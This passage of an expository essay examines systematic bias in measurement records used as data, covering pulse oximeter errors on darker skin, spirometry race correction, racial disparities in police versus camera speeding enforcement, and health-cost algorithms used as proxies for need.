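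Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a diode emits half its red light at 650 nanometres and half at 670, and a heartbeat dims the 650 nm light by 2.0% and the 670 nm light by 1.6%. If skin passes both equally, the average dimming is 1.8%. If it passes 20% of the 650 nm light and 30% of the 670 nm light, the light that gets through is 40% 650 nm and 60% 670 nm, and the average dimming is 1.76%. R is then about 2% lower. On a calibration line of SpO2 = 110 − 25R, a patient whose oxygen level is 85% would get a reading of 85.6%.

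The choice of volunteers determines which patients get the wrong reading. Benner and colleagues estimate that about 85% of volunteers are usually light-skinned, so the calibration line fits light skin best and the device reads too high for dark skin. If most volunteers had dark skin, the device would read too low for light-skinned patients and give them more false alarms. A mixed group would change how the error is divided between patients but would not remove it.

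In *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models*, Chan, Rathod and Franklin (2025) simulated light passing through six layers of skin and found an error in the same direction. They used two exact wavelengths, but R still fell as melanin increased, so the range of wavelengths may not be the whole explanation. Their simulated sensor measured light reflected from the skin over a very short distance, so the result may not apply to a fingertip clip, which shines light through the finger.

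### Five home oximeters against arterial blood

Laboratory researchers had reported that some oximeters read too high in people with dark skin long before Sjoding and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2020 with a study of hospital records. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* reports that the study covered 10,000 patients and that Black patients were two to three times as likely as White patients to have low blood oxygen that the oximeter missed. Such studies depend on which patients doctors sent for a blood test, and many use race as a substitute for skin tone. Two of the largest studies to recruit patients specifically to investigate the problem, with about 400 people each, reached different conclusions about whether skin tone mattered, and both assessed skin tone subjectively.

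Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had supplied to covid patients for use at home. The participants were 903 adults on ventilators in 24 intensive care units. The researchers deliberately recruited a high proportion of people with dark skin, and they measured the colour of the back of each patient's hand with a handheld spectrophotometer. Just before each routine arterial blood sample, staff put two of the oximeters on the patient's hand and wrote down the readings. The study ran from June 2022 to August 2024 and produced 11,018 pairs of readings.

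At the same arterial oxygen level, all five pulse oximeter models gave higher readings for patients with darker skin. On average, a typical dark-skinned patient's reading was 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher than a typical light-skinned patient's, depending on the model.

The health service had told patients at home to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower. Martin and colleagues therefore counted how often an oximeter showed more than 94% when the arterial level was 92% or less. Across oximeter models, this false negative rate ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for light-skinned patients and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark-skinned patients. False positives became less common as skin got darker.

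Martin and colleagues consider it too simple to say that oximeters work worse on dark skin. Every oximeter model read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, so an upward shift in readings on darker skin increases the error in very sick patients but can reduce it in healthier ones. The oximeters also tended to be worse at separating patients with low oxygen from the rest when skin was darker, and a higher alarm threshold for dark-skinned patients wouldn't correct that.

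The participants were much sicker than most people who use these devices at home. Poor circulation in the fingers can increase the error, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary use. The five models were also cheap, and more expensive hospital monitors may perform differently. However, *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena et al., 2022) found larger errors in Black patients on the general wards of American veterans' hospitals.

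These findings contradict the strongest version of the claim that automation removes bias, which predicts that a machine's errors will be the same for every group. They don't show that doctors would do better by looking at the patient, because Martin and colleagues didn't test doctors.

### Why a small error misses so many patients

Most patients with an oximeter reading of 94% have a true level near 94%. The few whose true level is far lower are in danger, and a small shift in the average error can greatly increase their number. Benner and colleagues calculated this effect for occult hypoxaemia, which means an arterial level below 88% when the oximeter shows 92% or more. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr and colleagues, 2024), which pooled the results of earlier studies, supplied their error figures. On average, oximeters read 0.44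 points too high in White patients and 1.16 points too high in Black patients, and the standard deviations of the errors were 3.80 and 4.48 points respectively.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability that a patient with a reading of 94% is really below 88% is

1 − Φ((94 − 88 − μ)/σ)

where μ is the average error, σ is its standard deviation and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The answer is about 7% for White patients and 14% for Black patients. Over all readings from 92% to 100%, the model predicts occult hypoxaemia in 2.6% of White and 5.4% of Black patients, a ratio of 2.1. The ratio that Parr and colleagues found in real patients was 1.84.

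The same formula can separate the effect of the average error from the effect of the spread. The table also gives the accuracy root mean square (A_RMS), which manufacturers use to report accuracy. It combines the average error μ and the spread σ as √(μ² + σ²).

| Average error | Standard deviation | A_RMS | Chance that a reading of 94% hides a level below 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (White patients) | 3.80 (White patients) | 3.83 | 7.2% |
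| 1.16 (Black patients) | 3.80 (White patients) | 3.97 | 10.1% |
| 0.44 (White patients) | 4.48 (Black patients) | 4.50 | 10.7% |
| 1.16 (Black patients) | 4.48 (Black patients) | 4.63 | 14.0% |

Here the larger spread in errors is as harmful as the larger average error. It complicates correcting each patient's readings by a fixed amount, as observatories did with their astronomers. Valbuena and colleagues found that even after an oximeter had recently agreed with a blood test, a later normal reading was less reassuring for a Black patient than for a White one.

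The table also shows why the usual accuracy test can overlook the bias. Raising the average error from 0.44 to 1.16 increases missed cases by about 40% but A_RMS by only 4%. A_RMS also showed no clear pattern by skin tone in Martin and colleagues' own data. Yet the international standard in force during their study relied on A_RMS alone, required tests on only ten people, and set no requirements for skin tone.

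It is less certain how much harm the missed cases cause. Patients with occult hypoxaemia tend to do worse than those without it, but Parr and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about differences in harm between racial groups.

### The error inside a dataset

In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could work out a patient's ethnicity from measurements such as heart rate and blood oxygen. They used records from American intensive care units in 2014 and 2015. For the main comparison, they matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients by age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness, and trained several kinds of model to tell the two groups apart.

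One version of the model used heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings, and reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.72. Another used the same heart and breathing rates, but with oxygen levels from a line in the artery, and reached only 0.60. The model scores how likely each patient is to be Black, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Black patient scores higher than a randomly chosen White patient. The first version would therefore rank about 72 of every 100 such pairs correctly, and the second about 60. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

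The heart and breathing rates were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the oxygen data. The median oximeter reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients, while the arterial medians were nearly equal, at 97.6% and 97.4%. One would expect this if the oximeters were reading too high in Black patients. For blood pressure, models using arm-cuff readings reached 0.64 and models using arterial-line readings reached 0.63, so replacing an invasive measurement with a more convenient one doesn't always add information about ethnicity.

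But an AUC measures how well a model can separate two groups, not the size of an instrument's error, and even a perfect instrument would help to separate them if their health or treatment differed. When Velichkovska and colleagues used only measurements from arterial lines, including blood pressure, the AUC was still 0.64. They suggest that the severity score may not capture how ill each group was, or that doctors may have chosen different kinds of patients for an arterial line. Oximeters also usually take readings much more often than staff take blood samples, which could give a model more data. The records also contained patients' ethnicity rather than their skin tone.

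The study also doesn't show that any medical AI treated patients worse. Whether one did would depend partly on how developers used the readings. If the oximeter reading is the label, a model will learn to predict oxygen levels that are too high for dark-skinned patients, and more records of the same kind won't fix the error. If the reading is only an input and the label comes from arterial blood, the model might use hints about ethnicity to correct the reading.

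### The spirometer's race correction

Spirometers have had a correction of this kind for decades, but without a reference measurement to support it. A patient blows into the device as hard as possible, and it records the volume of air in litres. Software then compares that volume with the one expected from a healthy person of the same age, height, sex and, until recently, race. According to *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, older equations multiplied the expected volume by 0.88 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients.

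Suppose a White man and a Black man of the same age and height each blow 3.1 litres into a spirometer. The expected volume is 4.0 litres for the White man and 3.52 litres for the Black man, so the White man has 78% of his expected volume and the Black man has 88%. A clinic that investigates anyone below 80% would send the White man for more tests and tell the Black man that his lungs were normal. The spirometer may have measured both breaths perfectly. The difference comes from a value judgement in the measurement about what counts as healthy.

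The correction was meant to account for a difference in lung function. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* reports that surveys find lung function 12% to 15% lower in Black people than in White people of the same age, sex and height. If that difference is harmless, a single standard will label healthy Black people as ill. The scholar Lundy Braun and other critics reply that race is a social category and a poor guide to genetic differences. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* lists childhood pollution and poor nutrition among the more plausible explanations. If these cause the difference, the correction treats damaged lungs as normal for Black patients.

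Braun has traced the correction's history to American plantations, where the physician Samuel Cartwright used spirometer measurements to argue that enslaved people had inferior lungs. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* goes further and attributes the invention of the spirometer itself to racist motives. This history is a good reason to distrust the correction, but it doesn't show whether the correction is accurate.

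No blood test can show how much air a particular person should be able to breathe out, so researchers can only test predictive validity, which is whether the classifications predict illness and death. The same paper cites studies in which low lung function carried a similar risk of death whatever the patient's race, and race-adjusted equations predicted clinical events no better than race-neutral ones. In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single set of equations for everyone, called GLI Global. These are race-neutral only in that they don't require the patient's race as an input. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that they are a weighted average of the earlier race-specific equations.

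Diao, He and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* that the change might alter the classification of breathing impairment for 12.5 million people in the United States, medical impairment ratings for 8.2 million and eligibility for certain jobs for 2.3 million. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, gives some of the results by race. Diagnoses of breathing impairment without airway obstruction could rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans.

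Yet the old and new equations predicted health outcomes about equally well. Among people of the same race, age, sex and height, changing the expected volume moves some of them across a cutoff but leaves their order from weakest to strongest lungs unchanged. A measure of how well the results rank patients will therefore barely change, even though crossing the cutoff may affect whether someone gets a pension.

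A diagnosis of impairment can also harm a patient. It may bring earlier treatment or compensation, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2024) lists disqualification from firefighting among the effects that Diao and colleagues examined. Lung tests can also influence chemotherapy doses and insurance premiums. So a Black firefighter with healthy lungs could lose a job because of the same change that gets a sick Black veteran a larger pension. White patients with real lung disease may also be worse off, because the new equations predict lower normal lung function for them. Researchers who persuaded the American Medical Association to change its impairment guidelines warn against relying too heavily on "objective" cutoffs, according to Mass General Brigham's *Efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments*.

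Many of the people who use the equations don't fully understand them. *From Recommendation to Reality* describes a survey in which most clinicians supported the change, but only half could correctly answer two questions about how it would affect results. The reform also leaves out some measurements, such as total lung volume, for which the standard equations are still based entirely on European populations. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports that when one hospital laboratory replaced older equations with these, 34% of lung volume tests in Black patients changed from normal to abnormal, compared with 5% in White patients.

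An AI developer is therefore better off with the measurement in litres than with the hospital's interpretation of it, which depends on the equations the hospital was using that year. Raw speeds are better data than speeding tickets for the same reason.

### Repairing the oximeter

Researchers found the oximeter's error, measured it and proposed ways to fix it, which is a fair point in favour of trusting physical sensors. Benner and colleagues recommend using light of a single wavelength, for instance from lasers. They estimate that this would reduce occult hypoxaemia by 83% in Black patients and by 65% in White patients, whose skin also contains some melanin. These figures are rough because they come from drawing a straight line through the average errors for two groups and extending it to skin with no melanin. If Chan and colleagues are right that R changes even at exact wavelengths, the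 benefit will be smaller. Lasers would also have to be safe for the skin, and manufacturers would need a reason to switch.

Chan and colleagues propose adding a term for melanin to the calibration formula, which greatly reduced the error in their simulations. They also cite an earlier attempt to adjust readings for measured skin tone, which made readings more accurate for people with dark skin but less accurate for others. But any such formula, unlike the spirometer's correction, can be checked against arterial blood.

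Manufacturers have started to present the problem as solved. In June 2026 Medtronic announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared an oximeter system tested across the full range of skin tones. Masimo (2026) announced clearance of another new oximeter technology in October. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reported an A_RMS of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a new Philips sensor. That is a good result, but it doesn't rule out different average errors for different skin tones. If the sensor read on average 0.75 points too low in light-skinned people and 0.75 too high in dark-skinned people, with a standard deviation of 1.41 in both groups, each group would have an A_RMS of 1.6%, but their average errors would differ by 1.5 points.

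The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) recommends testing that gap directly in at least 150 volunteers, with at least a quarter of them in each of three bands of skin tone. The difference in average error between the bands should be less than 1.5 points when arterial oxygen is above 85%, and less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. Martin and colleagues think the 1.5-point limit may be too generous, because differences of 0.6 to 1.5 points in their study were associated with large differences in missed cases. The draft is somewhat stricter than it looks, since a manufacturer would have to show with statistical confidence that the gap is below the limit, but a device with a true gap of 0.6 points could still pass easily.

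The guidance was not yet final in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency had made finishing it a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027. Even a final version would contain recommendations, not legal requirements. ISO has already updated the international standard. *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), published in April, requires more volunteers with a wider range of skin tones, lowers the permitted A_RMS and requires manufacturers to determine whether the average error varies with skin pigmentation.

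All this took a long time, even though the reference measurement was good. Oximeters went on sale in the 1980s, and researchers have reported links between skin tone and accuracy over the past four decades. One of the laboratory studies that the FDA cites as evidence dates from 2005, twenty years before the draft. The agency issued its first warning in February 2021, after the Sjoding study, then held two expert panels and missed its own target for publishing the draft, as Healthcare Dive reported. Arterial blood tests were available throughout, but the accuracy standard didn't require anyone to compare the errors by skin tone.

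Better oximeters also won't correct the readings that hospitals have already stored. The FDA's draft recommends that manufacturers retest older models, but no one can retake the readings in the 2014 and 2015 records. To correct them, a developer would need to know each patient's skin tone and which model of oximeter the hospital used. The records that Velichkovska and colleagues used give ethnicity, which is only a rough guide to skin tone.

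## People and machines recording the same behaviour

The oximeter studies compared one machine with a better one, not with a doctor's judgement. Speeding allows a comparison between people and machines, because a police officer, a roadside camera and a driver's phone can all record the same kind of driving on the same roads.

### Phone data against police citations

Police records include only the drivers whom officers chose to stop. In *High-Frequency Location Data Show That Race Affects the Likelihood of Being Stopped*, List, Brandon and colleagues (2023) explain that this can make comparisons of fines misleading. If officers stop minority drivers at any speed but white drivers only for the worst speeding, the fines in the record will be for different driving.

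The same researchers also measured speeding without relying on police records, using location data from Lyft, an American company whose app connects passengers with people who drive their own cars. Each driver's phone reports its location while the driver is working. In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used these reports for 222,838 drivers in Florida, calculating each car's speed from the distance between two locations recorded 10 seconds apart.

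They then matched official records of speeding citations to Lyft drivers by licence number and time. An officer may record the time slightly wrong, so the researchers looked for the nearest earlier moment when the car slowed for a reason other than a passenger. To decide which location report had led to the citation, they preferred reports from a road with the speed limit the officer had noted, then the fastest of those, then the one closest to the stop. This procedure could pick the wrong moment, but it is the same for every driver, so it is unlikely to create a racial difference.

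At the same speed, officers were 24 to 33% more likely to cite a minority driver (Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander) than a white one, and minority drivers paid 23 to 34% more in fines. The drivers compared were in the same place at the same time, so heavier patrols in minority neighbourhoods can't explain the result. The absolute difference is small, at most about one extra citation in 28 years of full-time driving, but mainly because these drivers were not speeding in 85% of the location reports.

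In this case an automatic record revealed a human bias that the police's own records could not have shown. The phone data didn't include race, so the researchers also relied on information people had given. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) explains that 45.7% of the drivers were registered Florida voters who had reported their own race. The researchers trained a model on these drivers to predict race from photographs, names and home addresses. If the model's mistakes were unrelated to speeding and citations, they would have mixed the two groups together and made the difference between them look smaller than it was.

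Lyft drivers have good reasons to avoid traffic violations, and the analysis included only about 1,400 citations, so the effect may differ in size for other drivers or in other states. Aggarwal and colleagues also found no evidence that minority drivers had more accidents or reoffended more often, and they took this to suggest that the officers were acting from animus. That conclusion is less secure than the effect itself, because a moderate difference in reoffending would be hard to detect with so few citations, and location data don't show whether a car was weaving or had a broken light.

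The speed on a police ticket may not be the speed the radar measured. In Florida the fine jumps when a driver is 10 mph over the limit, and officers often write down 9 for someone who was going faster. Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, found that Florida Highway Patrol officers gave minority drivers this discount less often, and estimated that 42% of officers discriminated. Quartz's *New research shows racial bias is often about who the police go easy on* reports that about 35% of white drivers' tickets were for 9 mph over, compared with 25% of minority drivers' tickets, though regional differences account for part of the gap. A developer could easily mistake these speeds for radar readings, and a model trained on them would underestimate how far white drivers exceed the limit.

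### Camera tickets and police stops in Chicago

*Racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) compares tickets from traffic cameras with stops by police officers in Chicago. *Study finds racial bias in traffic stops by Chicago police* (Dean, 2024) reports that the 2019 records included more than 700,000 tickets from about 160 cameras and nearly 650,000 police stops. To find out who was driving on each road, the researchers used data from Replica, a company that models traffic from mobile phone locations. The data covered 46 million trips on a typical day in 2020 before the pandemic, and the researchers estimated drivers' race from the census areas where the drivers lived.

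On roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the camera tickets but made up about 70% of the people whom police stopped. To turn these shares into a comparison between individual drivers, let d be the Black share of drivers and s the Black share of tickets or stops. The rate for Black drivers, relative to the rate for everyone else on the road, is

[s / (1 − s)] / [d / (1 − d)]

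On roads where half the drivers were Black, they received 54% of camera tickets and 70% of police stops. A Black driver was therefore about 1.2 times as likely as another driver on the same road to get a camera ticket, and about 2.3 times as likely to be stopped by police. The gap in police stops was even larger between white drivers and everyone else. On roads where half the drivers were white, they made up less than 20% of stops, so other drivers were stopped at more than four times their rate.

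Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers who use roads like these, half of them Black, and trains one model on the camera record and another on the police record to predict which customers are risky. Suppose also that each record contains 1,000 of the customers. The camera record will contain 540 Black customers and 460 others, so the model trained on it will estimate the risk at 10.8% for Black customers and 9.2% for the others. The police record will contain 700 and 300, so the model trained on that will estimate 14% and 6%. If the two groups drive the same way, the correct figure for both is 10%, so the camera model is wrong by 0.8 percentage points for each group and the police model by 4.

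The insurer could remove race from the model's inputs, but in a city where many neighbourhoods are mostly Black or mostly white, a home address would supply much of the same information. List and colleagues make a similar point about existing insurance rates. Because rates typically go up after a speeding citation, a pricing rule that doesn't use race can still charge minority drivers more for the same driving.

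It isn't clear why the camera ratio is 1.2 and not 1. In University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*, Nebiyou Tilahun, one of the researchers, suggests that another factor, such as drivers' ages, may be responsible. According to the University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024), the excess of tickets and stops did not appear on roads where more than 70% of users were Black.

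### Two weaknesses in the Chicago comparison

The difference between 1.2 and 2.3 may not be entirely due to the officers, because the two records cover different offences. The cameras recorded speeding, which accounted for only 3% of the Chicago traffic stops in the data Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) analysed in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*. David Levinson, another of the Chicago researchers, acknowledges that the comparison assumes racial differences in speeding are similar to those in other traffic violations. If Black drivers in Chicago tend to have older cars with more broken lights, for example, police would stop them more often even if every officer were impartial.

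The researchers also determined race differently for the two records. For police stops, they used the officer's report. Cameras don't record race, so for camera tickets they inferred it from the census tract the ticket was mailed to, a small area with a few thousand residents. This method can hide differences between neighbours.

Suppose a road's drivers come in equal numbers from two tracts, one 80% Black and the other 20% Black, and that Black drivers are twice as likely as others to get a ticket. Black drivers will then get 67% of the tickets, and 60% of all tickets will go to the first tract and 40% to the second. A researcher who divides each tract's tickets according to its population will estimate the Black share as 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%. If the tracts were 95% and 5% Black, the estimate would be 63.5%, much closer to the true 67%. Segregation in Chicago therefore makes the method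 more accurate, but the true camera ratio could still be noticeably higher than 1.2.

Officers make mistakes about race too. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* reports that police in three other states recorded different races for 9% of the drivers they stopped more than once. Three quarters of these cases involved confusion between Hispanic and white, which wouldn't affect the Black share of stops.

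An older and smaller study, Quintanar's *Man vs. machine* (2017), avoided both weaknesses. It compared police speeding tickets with tickets from camera vans in Lafayette, Louisiana, in late 2007 and early 2008. The vans photographed the drivers, so Quintanar could judge their race and sex from the pictures. Drivers ticketed by police were consistently more likely to be women than those ticketed by the vans. They were also generally more likely to be Black, but this result depended more on the method of analysis. Police mostly ticketed people driving 16 to 20 mph over the limit, while most van tickets were for lower speeds.

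Quintanar calls the van tickets an "entirely objective measure" of the people speeding at a given location. That is reasonable for a single location, but not for the whole city, because the city picked the locations at random from a list it had compiled from accident statistics and requests for vans in particular places.

### Why Black households still get more camera tickets

Levinson (2024), in *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, calls cameras "equal opportunity ticketers". Yet ProPublica's *Chicago's Race-Neutral Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most* found that between 2015 and 2019, households in majority-Black and majority-Hispanic ZIP codes received camera tickets at about twice the rate of households in majority-white ones. Households averaged about four tickets in majority-Black ZIP codes, more than three in Hispanic ones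 and fewer than two in white ones. Majority-Black ZIP codes contained 27% of households but received 38% of the tickets.

Both findings can be correct because they answer different questions. Xu and colleagues compared the people ticketed on a road with the people driving on it. ProPublica compared the tickets that arrived in a neighbourhood with the number of households there. An invented city with two cameras shows how the results can diverge:

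| Camera | Black drivers | Other drivers | Share of drivers speeding | Tickets to Black drivers | Tickets to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, fast road | 800 | 200 | 10% | 80 | 20 |
| Narrow road by a park | 200 | 800 | 3% | 6 | 24 |
| Both roads | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 86 | 44 |

On each road, Black drivers receive tickets in exact proportion to their numbers. Across the city, they receive almost twice as many as everyone else because more of them drive on the road where everyone speeds. A study of households would therefore find a large disparity that a study of individual roads would not.

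In Chicago, ProPublica's reporters visited a speed camera on West 127th Street, in a majority-Black neighbourhood. It stands beside a steel plant on a four-lane road with a pavement on only one side. Another camera, in a whiter and richer area, overlooks a two-lane stretch of West Montrose Avenue with a pedestrian island and bright crosswalks. Both roads have a 30 mph speed limit. In 2020 the first camera issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 mph over the limit, and the second issued five.

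These are extreme examples, and the counts aren't adjusted for traffic volume. But among cameras near parks, the ten that issued the most tickets of this kind were all on four-lane roads, and six were in majority-Black census tracts. Of the ten that issued the fewest, eight were on two-lane roads and two were in majority-Black tracts.

Ticket rates depend on how many trips people make as well as which roads they use. Black residents of Chicago have longer commutes, and in 2020, when fewer of them could work from home, the ticket rate in majority-Black ZIP codes rose to more than three times the rate in white ones. The change was in who drove past the cameras, not in how biased the cameras were. ProPublica's figures also include red-light cameras, which issue about half of the city's camera tickets and which Xu and colleagues left out.

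Sutton and Tilahun (2022), in *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, studied 2.7 million tickets for the city government and reached a similar conclusion. Households in majority-Black census tracts received the most tickets, followed by those in majority-Latino tracts, even after accounting for nearby cameras, road density and access to shops. Tilahun also worked on the later study with Xu, so the two results do not come from entirely separate research teams.

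### Where Chicago puts its cameras

The city does not appear to have caused this by putting more cameras in Black neighbourhoods, since Sutton and Tilahun found no significant difference in the number of cameras nearby. The placement rules partly explain the similar numbers. According to the City of Chicago's *Automated Enforcement Program 2023 Annual Report*, speed cameras may operate only within an eighth of a mile of a school or park, and each of six regions must have at least 10% of the zones with cameras. Within those limits, officials rank possible sites mainly by past crashes and the number of children living nearby, then consider speed studies and residents' requests.

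Areas with the same number of speed cameras can produce different numbers of records because the cameras run for different hours. Cameras near schools operate only on school days, at most from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., while those near parks typically run from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. every day the park is open. Sutton and Tilahun found that school cameras made up 41% of speed cameras but issued 20% of the tickets. In majority-Latino areas, 71% of the speed cameras were near schools, and cameras there issued fewer tickets per passing vehicle than cameras elsewhere. A researcher who looked only at the tickets might conclude that people drive more carefully in Latino areas, when the cameras there are on for fewer hours.

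Red-light cameras have a similar problem near motorways. Cameras within 350 feet of a motorway make up about 13% of the total but issue 31% of red-light tickets, and they are disproportionately in Black neighbourhoods. Sutton and Tilahun recommended that the city examine which turns or other movements led to these tickets and set fines according to the danger.

Whether this counts as systematic error depends on what the record is supposed to measure. If it is meant to show how often people speed past a camera, the record from West 127th Street may be perfectly accurate. If it is meant to show how carefully a person drives, it mixes the effect of the road with the driver's care. Someone who gets three tickets on West 127th Street might get none on West Montrose Avenue while driving just as carefully.

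An insurer could reasonably say that it doesn't care why a customer is in danger. Wide roads are more dangerous, and Black residents of Chicago die in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents, so a record that reflects both the driver and the road could predict crashes quite well. It would be much less suitable for hiring bus drivers, because the employer will choose the route.

The amount drivers owe is a worse proxy for either purpose. A $100 ticket can grow to $244 with late penalties, and Sutton and Tilahun found that low-income residents incurred extra fees on 46% of their tickets, compared with 17% for upper-income residents. If every late ticket reached $244, a $100 ticket would cost low-income drivers about $166 on average and upper-income drivers about $124. A model that used unpaid fines as a sign of reckless driving would partly measure poverty.

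Chicago also lowered its threshold for speeding fines in March 2021, when it began fining people who were 6 to 10 mph over the limit. Where to set the threshold is a value judgement, and it affects the record however accurate the cameras are. ProPublica describes a driver, Rodney Perry, who received eight speeding tickets that year, five of them for going 6 or 7 mph over. Under the old rule he would have had three. City officials already knew about the racial disparity when they made the change, which they defended by citing a sharp rise in traffic deaths.

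The cameras do seem to save lives. Sutton and Tilahun estimated that the cameras reduced fatal and severe-injury crashes by 15%, though the number of tickets a camera issued had little relationship to how much it improved safety. The city later moved 16 speed cameras in response to the study.

### Where police look for speeders

Neither camera tickets nor police stops show how much speeding happens where there is no camera or officer. Cai and colleagues tried to measure this with telematics, the location and speed data that a phone or vehicle sends during a drive. The company Cambridge Mobile Telematics supplied totals from about 25 million trips by 270,000 drivers in ten American cities, including Chicago. For each police beat, or patrol area, the totals showed the share of driving time spent at least 15 km/h (about 9 mph) over the limit.

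This share was almost unrelated to the racial makeup of the beat's residents, with a correlation of 0.04. That seems hard to reconcile with ProPublica's finding about wide roads in Black neighbourhoods, but Cai and colleagues averaged over all the local roads in a beat and left out motorways, while ProPublica looked at the few spots with the most and fewest tickets. If speeding is about equally common across neighbourhoods, the gap in tickets per household may be partly due to which stretches of road the city watches. No one seems to have tested this by comparing speeds on Chicago roads with and without cameras.

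The researchers then compared speeding with nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding. In simplified form, their model was

expected stops = driving time × e^(βr + γs + c)

where r is the share of the beat's residents who are not white, s is the amount of speeding and c allows for differences between cities and years. If β is zero, police stop people equally often in white and non-white areas that have the same amount of driving and speeding. To compare a beat that is 75% non-white with one that is 25% non-white, multiply β by 0.5 and raise e to that power.

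The average β across the ten cities was 0.34, so the mostly non-white beat would have about 20% more stops for the same driving. But β varied widely between cities. In Mesa, Arizona, it was 2.16, which means almost three times as many stops in the mostly non-white beat. In Houston it was −1.18, which means about 45% fewer, although a different statistical model put Houston's figure close to zero.

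These differences arise partly because police concentrate speed enforcement in a few places. In each city, areas with 10% of the population accounted for between 56% and 76% of speeding stops. If those areas are mostly Black or mostly white, the drivers whom police stop will be too. Cai and colleagues stress that this can happen without any intention to discriminate. A risk model trained on the stops would still rate people in heavily patrolled areas as more dangerous drivers, and a department that used its predictions to plan patrols would then collect more records from the same streets.

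The Lyft study couldn't have found this, because it compared drivers in the same place. It isolated the officer's decision about a particular car, which a camera would take over, whereas Cai and colleagues isolated the decision about where to look, which people still have to make when they use cameras. A household's tickets depend on both decisions. Cameras appear to remove much of the bias in how particular cars are treated, but they can't correct bias in where people choose to look, so the evidence from speeding mostly favours the relocation view.

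The telematics data also have selection problems. Drivers who share their data may be more careful than others, and they may be more common in some neighbourhoods. The company adjusted for where drivers lived, which corrects the second problem better than the first. When the researchers repeated the analysis with data from TomTom, a navigation company, the differences between cities were similar but the average racial disparity was larger.

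### Why speeding is an easy case

Speed has a unit, two unrelated instruments can measure it at the same moment, and most roads have a posted limit to compare it with. Researchers can also test whether their results depend on how they define speeding. Cai and colleagues tried several thresholds, including percentages above the limit, and their main results held.

The gap was far larger than the one for speeding when the researchers counted traffic stops of every kind. All ten cities had more stops in beats with more non-white residents, and on average a beat that was 75% non-white had about twice as many as one that was 25% non-white. But phones don't record how many cars have broken tail lights or expired registrations, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gap came from differences in policing and how much from differences in the cars.

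## Records used as training targets

Organisations that want to predict a patient's need for care or the amount of crime in a district usually train algorithms on existing records instead of paying people to label examples. They already keep these records for other reasons, and they include the bills an insurer pays, the tests doctors order and the arrests police make. Using them removes the labeller whose prejudices an algorithm could copy, but each record exists because somebody decided to treat, test or arrest a person, and those decisions may differ between groups whose needs or behaviour are the same.

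### Medical bills as a measure of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because this help is expensive, they use software to choose who receives it. By industry estimates in 2019, such software scored about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital. Outside researchers rarely see how such a product works, but this team had its inputs, scores and training target, along with the patients' later medical records.

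The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the total cost of the patient's care in the next. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

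As a prediction of spending, the score was close to what statisticians call calibrated across groups, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

The score was not calibrated for illness, since Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs showed that Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.

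The two findings are consistent because less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, a difference of $1,801 a year among those with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients were billed for less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to White doctors.

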